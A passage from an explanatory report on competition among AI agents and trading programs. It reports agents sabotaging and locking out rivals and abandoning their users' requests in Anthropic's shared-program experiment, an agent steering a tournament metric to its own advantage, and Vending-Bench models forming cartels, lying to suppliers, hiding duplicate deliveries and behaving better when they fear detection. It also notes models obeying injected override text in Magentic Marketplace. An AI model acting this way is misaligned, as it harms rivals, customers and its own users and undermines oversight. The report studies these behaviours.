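units in a round that starts with *S* units. It gains 10 units when it is half full, but only 8.4 when it contains 30. If the agents take 12 units a round, the reserve must shrink, and below the halfway point each loss also slows the refilling. The researchers held demand constant and varied the refill rate, so that demand was below, equal to, 10% above or 20% above the fastest possible refilling.

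All three models overdrew the reserve when demand exceeded its maximum refill rate and preserved it otherwise. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents requested an average of 1.21 times the rate in each of the first 12 rounds. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the average reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest. The agents then needed more backup energy, and repeated deep discharge reduced how much the reserve could hold.

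When demand exceeds the maximum refill rate, no plan can meet it in full forever, so agents can save the reserve only by forgoing some of its energy early on. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a central planner would do and what four selfish but patient optimisers would do, with a discount factor of 0.95, so that service 12 rounds later counts about 54% as much as service now. The reserve survives in both calculations, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapse. The agents looked more like selfish optimisers who care little about later rounds.

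This comparison describes how the reserve changed over time, not the agents' reasoning. An agent that values the future but misjudges how the reserve refills would produce the same pattern as an impatient one, so the experiment can't distinguish the two, although they would need different remedies. The agents here also had less help than those in GovSim, because nobody told them how total demand compared with the refill rate and they couldn't discuss it.

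### Groups of hundreds

Asking a model for a decision in every round becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had each model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short program, which could play any number of games. They told the models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write either selfish or collective strategies. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games, and groups of up to 256 strategies played each game for 20 rounds.

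In one of the games, a commons, *n* agents share a stock *S*. A restrained agent takes *S*/(2*n*) and a greedy one takes *S*/*n*. If all the agents are restrained, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but if all are greedy even once, nothing remains. Each strategy is given only the number of agents that were restrained in the previous round, so no agent can identify or punish a greedy one.

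The incentive to be greedy depends on group size. Suppose one agent is greedy in all 20 rounds and the rest always show restraint. The table compares each agent's total harvest with what it would have taken if all had shown restraint.

| Group size | Greedy agent | Each restrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +15% | −42% |
| 64 | +97% | −1.5% |

A greedy agent in a group of four depletes the stock so much that it loses most of its own advantage, but in a group of 64 it nearly doubles its harvest and barely affects the others.

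Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see which model and type of instruction others had chosen and how well they had done. Users tended to copy those who did better. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare was low. The simulation shows where such imitation leads but not how quickly real users would get there, and real users may have other reasons for choosing an assistant.

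The models also differed in how well their strategies performed together. In the commons game, telling Claude and Gemini to be selfish or collective changed their strategies less than it did in the other two games. A user who asks for a considerate assistant may therefore get one that behaves much like a selfish one. Developers can check for this before release by reading and testing the programs.

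### Seven small models and a crowded resource

Everyone benefits from restraint in a commons, but some resources work best when agents make different choices. If seven cars want two charging slots, two should drive up and five should wait. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents competing for a resource with a capacity of one to six. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If the number that try is within capacity, those that tried gain a point and the others lose one. If too many try, the system overloads and the scoring is reversed.

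The agents run on six old, small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, one of which appears twice. A model doesn't read about the game or choose an action. It sees the number of attempts in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. Outside code that knows the capacity adds up the probabilities the model gives to all digits within it. Call the result *q*, the predicted chance that there will be room. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability

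*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

where *p* is its disposition. If *q* is 0.3, a follower with *p* = 1 tries 30% of the time and an opponent of the prediction with *p* = 0 tries 70% of the time. An agent with *p* = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the model predicts.

Johnson compared five kinds of population. The simplest consists of identical, independent agents. The others add learning (agents adjust *p* according to their results), different models, or both. The last also has "tribes", in which agents join others with a similar disposition. Johnson ran the three kinds with different models 20 times at each capacity, for 500 rounds each, and calculated the results for the other two mathematically.

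When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population overloaded the system least, and identical agents that learned did worst. Above that level, the populations with both learning and different models did best. At a capacity of one, the population with tribes overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, while the followers in that population won 84.2% of their rounds. Johnson concludes that more sophisticated agents help when resources are plentiful but do harm when resources are scarce.

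An agent can have a high win rate without often getting the resource, because the agents that hold back win when a round is overloaded. At a capacity of one, followers rarely got the resource and earned most of their points by correctly predicting a crowd and staying away.

The comparison with the simplest population is also uneven. Johnson's summary describes it as identical language models, but in the calculation each agent tries to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so attempts match the capacity on average. The other populations cannot set this rate directly. In the populations with both learning and different models, dispositions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, so if all the models made the same prediction, an average of 3.5 agents would try at first, whatever the prediction or the capacity.

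Replacing the language models with coin flips reproduces much of the result. The table gives the chance of overload when seven agents decide independently, either at the correct rate or by flipping a fair coin.

| Capacity | Correct rate | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse up to a capacity of three and better from four onwards, and the ranking of Johnson's populations reverses at the same point. At a capacity of one, the fair coin's overload rate is 94%, close to the 91.5% of the population with tribes. Much of the apparent harm from sophistication under scarcity may therefore come from agents that try about half the time when they should try less often. The benefit when capacity is plentiful also comes with unused places, which the overload rate doesn't measure. At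 a capacity of six, fair coins fill an average of only 3.5 places.

Comparing populations with and without tribes is fairer, because they were otherwise the same. In groups of 15, tribes lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the group and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. Johnson explains that tribes limit how many agents move together. With tribes, seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, whereas without tribes all seven could in principle try to use the resource at once. But Johnson programmed the tribes, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form them on their own.

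The experiment doesn't compare weaker models with stronger ones, so it can't by itself support the title's claim about intelligence. Johnson cites a separate study with Mori in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game, and reports that larger, more capable models did worse.

### Flooding a job queue

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary computer work. Agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that tried to submit their jobs up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

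Polling resembles spending in a contest, but it also uses bandwidth the jobs need. Unlike the GovSim fishers, these agents had a tool that let them increase their demand thousands of times over without a new decision each time.

The result comes from a single run, and Anthropic doesn't report the model, the number of agents or how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood. It shows that agents can behave this way but not how often they do or how much work was lost. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents agree on rules might help, depending on their instructions and on how readily the underlying model cooperates.

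### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic attributes such failures partly to similarity between agents. Agents that share a model, a prompt and similar information tend to act alike, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a software project the same name. When other agents were asked to create something impressive, over half chose to build one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

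Agents that decide alike can overload a shared resource more often, even if average demand stays the same. Suppose a server can handle five agents at once and ten agents each try to use it 30% of the time, so that average demand is three agents. If they decide independently, more than five try to use it at once in about 5% of periods. If they always decide alike, all ten try to use it in 30% of periods and the server is idle in the other 70%.

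Similarity does harm in this example because the agents need to do different things. In GovSim, everybody can do well by taking 10 tons, so five copies of the same model tend to succeed together if the model understands the lake and fail together if it doesn't. Adding a different model can ruin the result for a group that would have succeeded, while a group that fails has no cautious agent to warn the rest.

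Many experiments deliberately use copies of the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one model for every agent in a GovSim team so that differences in ability don't create leaders or exploiters. This makes the cause of a result easier to identify but probably exaggerates how alike agents would be in practice. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, since they will have different histories and often run on different models, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

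Agents that use the same model can still avoid rushing for a resource together if each makes its own random choice. The agents in Johnson's simplest population are identical and avoid herding this way. Network protocols use the same idea by making computers wait a random time before sending again. A language-model agent could also randomise its choices if its developer or the system's operator told it to.

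### Prompts, horizons and feedback

The four experiments with published rules differ in several ways at once, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Agent's instruction | What it learns about the others | Can agents talk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Maximise long-run income | Each agent's catch | Yes |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Keep its own supply running | Nothing directly | No |
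| Willis and colleagues | Be selfish or collective | How many showed restraint | No |
| Johnson | None; predict the next digit | How many tried | No |

Agents in these experiments caused harm without being instructed to. GovSim's prompts avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation, yet the shared resource still collapsed with most of the models. Telling an agent to think about the long run wasn't enough to prevent collapse, because the agent also had to work out how its catch would affect the stock. The greedy newcomer and the selfish strategies are a different problem, since better foresight wouldn't stop an agent whose instructions tell it to ignore the future or the group.

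Better information about a shared resource seems to help agents conserve it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of industrial production and war in which agents draw on a shared natural environment and are falsely told by the researchers that green energy regenerates it. Agents depleted the environment less when they could see how much of it remained. Information about neighbours led them to attack more but also to preserve more of the environment.

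These games are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often deployed agents will exhaust a shared resource. If changing fish to rubbish can turn failure into success, the failure rate in one simulated lake is weak evidence of the rate on a real server. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a likely workplace parallel, in which a team of agents shares a fixed pool of credits for an online service. The pool refills every day, so agents that use it up lose at most a day's work, whereas a collapsed fishery in GovSim never recovers. An operator can also limit each agent's use, but the basic version of GovSim has no such limits.

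Deployment may also be harder because agents can have less information about the resource and its other users. Each agent in GovSim is told that it shares a lake with four others, how fast the fish multiply and what everyone caught the previous month. A deployed agent waiting for a job to start may be told only that the server hasn't accepted the job yet, and trying again is a reasonable response.

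## Experiments in which language-model agents sabotage, deceive or undercut rivals

Agents in the shared-lake and job-queue experiments could hurt one another only by taking too much. Other experiments let language-model agents shut a rival out of a computer, agree on a price and then undercut it, or lie in a negotiation.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model had to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and at the start none had any information about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

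The program could not end up in three languages at once, so each agent could finish its task only by replacing the others' work. As in a contest for a fixed prize, effort spent on winning produced nothing of value by itself. The agents also had to infer from the damage to their work that they had rivals.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Agents locked rivals out of the shared machine, wrote programs that repeatedly stopped rivals' work, and disguised their own code as something harmless or as another agent's. Nobody had told them to attack. Each had an ordinary instruction from its user, and the harm arose because the three instructions were incompatible.

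An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a solution. Many truces began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents then left written apologies, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide.

Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

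### Why greater capability did not prevent conflict

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended, and in some of them agents used force before that. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and negotiated. Anthropic counts such a run as a truce. It adds that models of this class often lock out their rivals first, and that a model with better technical skills can use force sooner.

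Anthropic blames the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent has reason to ask about a rival's instructions if it suspects there are any, but to escalate if it sees only hostility, and technical skill helps with either response. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that cutting off the others might harm real colleagues, but weighed that risk against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

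The truce rate may also depend on which other agents are involved. A truce needs every agent's consent, and Mythos 5 negotiated only with copies of itself. It might reach truces much less often against an agent like Opus 4.6 that keeps escalating.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a tournament comparing how fast the program ran in each language. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, saw that it would probably win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and warned itself in its reasoning not to be seen as "metric shopping". The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' requests.

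The tournament stopped the fighting, but it was decided on speed, which was only a proxy for what the users wanted. The agent that stood to gain from this criterion had helped to choose it. The agents also made a decision that their users should have made. Manheim's warning that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms applies here, even though the agents built this mechanism themselves.

Agents can get in each other's way even when they share a goal. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together in 12 hours. The groups of 80 running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, because changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still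 merged most of their work. The three agents who had to change the same program could not avoid conflict by working in separate files.

### Agreeing on a price

Rivals can also stop competing with each other, at a third party's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this kind of market Bertrand competition. In its simplest form, every customer buys from the cheapest seller.

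If the wholesale price is 10 and five sellers all charge 15, they split 100 customers and earn 100 each. If one seller lowers its price to 14.99, it gets all the customers and earns 499. Its rivals then have the same reason to undercut it, and the price falls to nearly 10. The sellers would all earn more if they could agree on 15 and trust one another to keep to it.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would only reduce everyone's margins, and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. Language-model agents can propose high prices to each other, whereas the Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues needed about a million steps to reach them by trial and error.

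Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because identical sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, just above cost. Anthropic does not report how far above the wholesale price these agents stayed.

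### Cartels in the vending-machine arena

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has studied competition over much longer periods. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating with them by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints. The multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each is scored on its own bank balance. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so the agents face much the same temptation as the sellers in the pricing game.

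| Round | Agents | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Agents coordinated prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol sold below the minimum it had proposed |
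| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.6 began by trying to recruit all three competitors into a cartel (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*). It proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and told one rival that another had already joined. Inc. adds that the model steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret.

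When the GPT-5.2 agent ran out of stock and asked to buy some, Opus 4.6 took advantage by raising its prices. It raised the price of Kit Kats by 75%, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Charging more to a buyer with no stock is not fraud, and GPT-5.2 may still have done better by paying than by leaving its machine empty. But if GPT-5.2 was also relying on Opus 4.6's bad advice about suppliers, Opus 4.6 had helped to cause the shortage it then profited from.

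### A model that lied less and lost more to fraud

Opus 4.8 behaved better in the May round but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no lies about refunds and no attempts to control a competitor through its supplies, though earlier Claude models had done both. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. After one agreement it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and it often threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than they had agreed.

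Opus 4.8 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the arena. In the single-player test, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes the model's differences from Opus 4.7 to a change in training. The company had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had made Opus 4.7 less honest. Opus 4.8 was more honest but also easier to cheat.

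Practice against dishonest opponents may plausibly teach a model both to recognise their tricks and to use them. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 did much better when it reasoned less. At the highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, filled its memory sooner and had to compress its notes more often. Even at the lower setting, it earned less than Opus 4.7.

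Deception returned with the next model tested, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model planned to make a competitor depend on buying stock from it, then dictate that competitor's prices. In five arena games, it was the only agent to propose collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both of them.

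Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more chances to propose a cartel. Andon Labs found that the share of Fable 5's emails that tried to coordinate prices was still more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

### A broken price agreement

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a vending simulation. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents soon began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but before long was selling below it.

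An agent that undercuts an agreed price takes customers from the rivals that keep to it, but those customers pay less than they would have under the agreement.

Claude Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 comes from the single-player test, where it had no rivals to collude with or betray. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both wrongly present that figure as its average against competitors. In the arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Sol had undercut the minimum price it proposed, but the balances don't show whether that is why it won.

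TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings could be true, because a model that rarely deceives in ordinary use may still do so when it has competitors and is scored on profit.

### No collusion, but lies to suppliers

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the September round, in which three new models played four games and never colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

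All three agents lied to suppliers instead. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

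A supplier that believes such a claim acts sensibly on false data, like the victim of input spoofing that Manheim describes. To beat an offer that never existed, it may sell at a price it would otherwise have refused.

GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7, from xAI, lied to both suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries.

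The September results also allow a comparison of the same models with and without competitors.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Every agent earned less when it had rivals. The three machines shared one location's customers, and some of the missing profit probably went to those customers as lower prices, so competition did not necessarily waste the difference.

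### Bargaining with a weaker agent

An agent can profit from a weaker one without lying. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a market in which Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting the employee it represented.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, all the agents used Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about this difference until they had rated the results. They carried out the deals from only one run, an all-Opus market that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

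In the runs that mixed Opus and Haiku agents, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

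Price differences moved money from one party to the other, so whatever a Haiku user lost, the other party gained. Missed deals can leave the whole group worse off, because a trade that both parties want benefits both. But some of the missed deals may have gone to an Opus user who wanted the same item, so the figure of two missed deals per person may overstate the group's loss.

People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale where 4 out of 7 meant fair to both sides, participants gave individual deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 when Opus had negotiated and 4.06 when Haiku had. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

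Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on how often items sold or at what price, once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices. A user with a weak agent therefore couldn't compensate by telling it to bargain harder.

Anthropic calls the project a pilot with self-selected volunteers and did not make the market especially competitive. The participants were colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Agents that work for companies may press a weaker counterpart harder or try to manipulate it.

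### Buyers that believe what they read

Microsoft tested manipulation in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents look for services such as restaurant meals and businesses' agents make them offers. Some businesses used false credentials, invented popularity or text meant to override the customer's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. GPT-4o and two smaller open models followed the overriding text and sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses.

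Honest businesses could also profit from a flaw in the buyers. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If deployed buyers behave this way, businesses have a reason to spend money on answering first and less reason to improve what they sell.

Anthropic's study of multi-agent systems measures a related weakness, agents' susceptibility to false reports. One agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, from the reports of four scouts. The scouts follow a script, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the agent that a scout may be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict a true report. When that rate was higher, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

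Making agents more suspicious would also cause problems. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. The agents in this test needed to give more weight to what a single colleague told them. Anthropic concludes that making agents more trusting or more suspicious in general would fix one failure but worsen the other.

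### Few games

Each round of the vending-machine arena consists of only a few games. Fable 5 was the only agent to propose cartels, but Andon Labs acknowledges that this finding is based on just five games. To get stronger evidence, it ran 24 more runs in its other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in ten.

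The absence of collusion in September's four games is also uncertain, because a group of agents that colluded in half its games would still have about a 6% chance of not colluding in any of four. Opus 5.5's thirty or so refusals are better evidence, because each was a separate occasion when it thought of colluding and decided against it.

Comparing rounds is even harder because a cartel needs at least two willing members, so the same model might collude in one round and not in another because its rivals changed. The shared-codebase experiment avoids this problem by using three copies of one model and 120 episodes, but it does not test mixed groups.

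### Simulated customers and a prompt about profit

Many of the agents in the arena identified it as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Andon Labs accepts that a model can justify misconduct on the grounds that no real person will suffer. Such a model might behave better in a real business if it recognised the business as real.

Awareness of the simulation sometimes had the opposite effect. Opus 4.8 turned down one proposal to raise prices because collusion was "probably against the rules". Anthropic designed the shared-program experiment after seeing similar behaviour in actual use, so at least that conflict doesn't depend on the agents thinking that nothing is at stake.

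The Vending-Bench prompt also instructs the agent to maximise its profits and states that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A person given those instructions might well cut corners too, but models given the same goal behave differently. GPT-6 Astra has the highest single-player average, at $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. In June, GPT-5.5 refused every cartel and still finished ahead of Fable 5. The instruction to maximise profit therefore doesn't force an agent to deceive or collude, and in these cases the honest agents earned more.

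Agents could report one another to the management for unfair behaviour, but no authority intervened during the simulated year. A real seller that behaved this way could lose its suppliers, face lawsuits or attract the attention of a competition authority. Because misconduct had few consequences, the arena is a poor guide to how often deployed agents would form cartels, but it does show what some models do when they expect no penalty.

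Penalties might have improved behaviour, since Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually did so because it feared the consequences. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons instead. A model that avoids collusion only out of fear may collude when it thinks nobody is looking. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. Fraud is easier to detect than a quiet agreement on prices, and Andon Labs speculates that what Fable 5 refused to do depended more on the risk of detection than on the harm. The company cautions against reading too much into a single evaluation.

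## Measurements and incidents on stock and futures exchanges

Unlike the vending-machine agents, whose money was simulated, trading programs compete for real money. Exchanges record every order they receive, so researchers can use the records to measure how much this competition costs other investors.

### Stale quotes

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an *order book*, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. An offer stays in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner withdraws it. The exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Market makers are firms that keep offers on both sides of the book. They earn the *spread*, the difference between their buying price and their higher selling price.

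Suppose a market maker offers to buy one share at £10.00 and to sell one at £10.02. Public news then raises the share's value to £10.05. The offer to sell is now a *stale quote*, because its price doesn't reflect the news. The market maker's program sends a message to withdraw it, while five rival programs send orders to buy at £10.02. If one of the buy orders arrives first, its owner pays £10.02 for a share worth £10.05, and the market maker loses 3p. The withdrawal and the other four buy orders then fail.

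*Latency arbitrage* is profit from reacting to public price news before others can update their quotes. It requires no secret information, and somebody profits even when all the programs are equally fast, because the exchange has to process one message first. In the example, six equally fast programs would each win one race in six, so the market maker would lose an average of 2.5p per race. It has to recover this from ordinary customers, by charging about a quarter of a penny more per trade if it makes ten ordinary trades between races.

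Each of the five rivals gains an average of 0.5p per race. A rival that became even slightly faster than the rest would win every race and gain 3p each time, so all of them have a reason to spend money on speed. This makes the race a contest, but it fits the definition of exploitation less well. The fastest program waits for news and profits from the market maker's slow reaction, but it does not lead the market maker into a losing position.

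### Faster trading for the same profit

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades near New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. When one price moves and the other hasn't yet followed, a trader can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one.

Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these price gaps fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract, and the number of gaps depended mainly on market volatility. Competition therefore raised the speed a trader needed but did not reduce the total profit available, which Budish and colleagues estimated at about $75 million a year for this one pair of products.

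Firms spent heavily to be first. One example in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) is a $300 million private cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip for a message from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster microwave links soon overtook it.

For this money, the public got two prices that agree about 90 milliseconds sooner. Budish and colleagues think this has no lasting social value. That is a judgement, but it is hard to think of an investment decision that would improve because a price became accurate a tenth of a second earlier. They blame the way exchanges process orders, and propose frequent batch auctions, in which speed would matter much less.

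### Counting the losers in London

A study of one pair of products can't show how common such races are. Ordinary market data don't help much, because an order that arrives too late isn't recorded in the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses a record that includes the failed attempts. The London Stock Exchange supplied this record of about 2.2 billion messages at the request of the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. The messages covered the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

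Aquilina and colleagues counted a set of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
- At least one tried to trade, while the others tried either to trade or to withdraw an offer.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first.

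To apply the last condition, they added the fastest reaction they observed, 29 microseconds, to the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

By this definition, shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order.

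Races in an average share in this group lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, but races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. An average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races proved unprofitable within a second.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against standing offers in races but had posted only 42% of those offers, so on balance they took money from slower firms. To avoid losses, they also tried to withdraw their own stale quotes about 35% of the time, compared with less than 8% for other firms.

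### What the races cost investors

Latency arbitrage cost about 53p for every £10,000 traded outside the races, and the average spread on £10,000 was a little over £3. Aquilina and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and conclude that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity, meaning the cost of being able to trade at once, by 17%. They assume that market makers would pass on the whole saving, as they would under perfect competition.

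The result depends heavily on how close together the messages must be to count as a race.

| Time allowed | Share of volume in races | Estimated cut in the cost of liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% |
| Main definition | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 42% |

A longer period includes races among firms with slower equipment. It may also include traders who reacted to the first trade rather than the news, so it is less certain that the highest figures measure latency arbitrage.

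Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Under their alternative definitions, the worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They extrapolated the worldwide figures from nine weeks of data from one exchange. They left out futures, currencies and bonds, where similar races occur, so the total for all markets could be higher.

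Firms compete to win these sums, but Aquilina and colleagues did not measure how much they spend to do so. Some of that spending goes to exchanges as fees for faster data and for space near the exchanges' computers, so not all of it is wasted.

Aquilina and colleagues accept that the cost is too small for households to worry about when they plan their savings, but a 17% reduction would matter to a large fund. The fast firms have a financial interest worth billions in keeping the present system.

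### The case for fast trading

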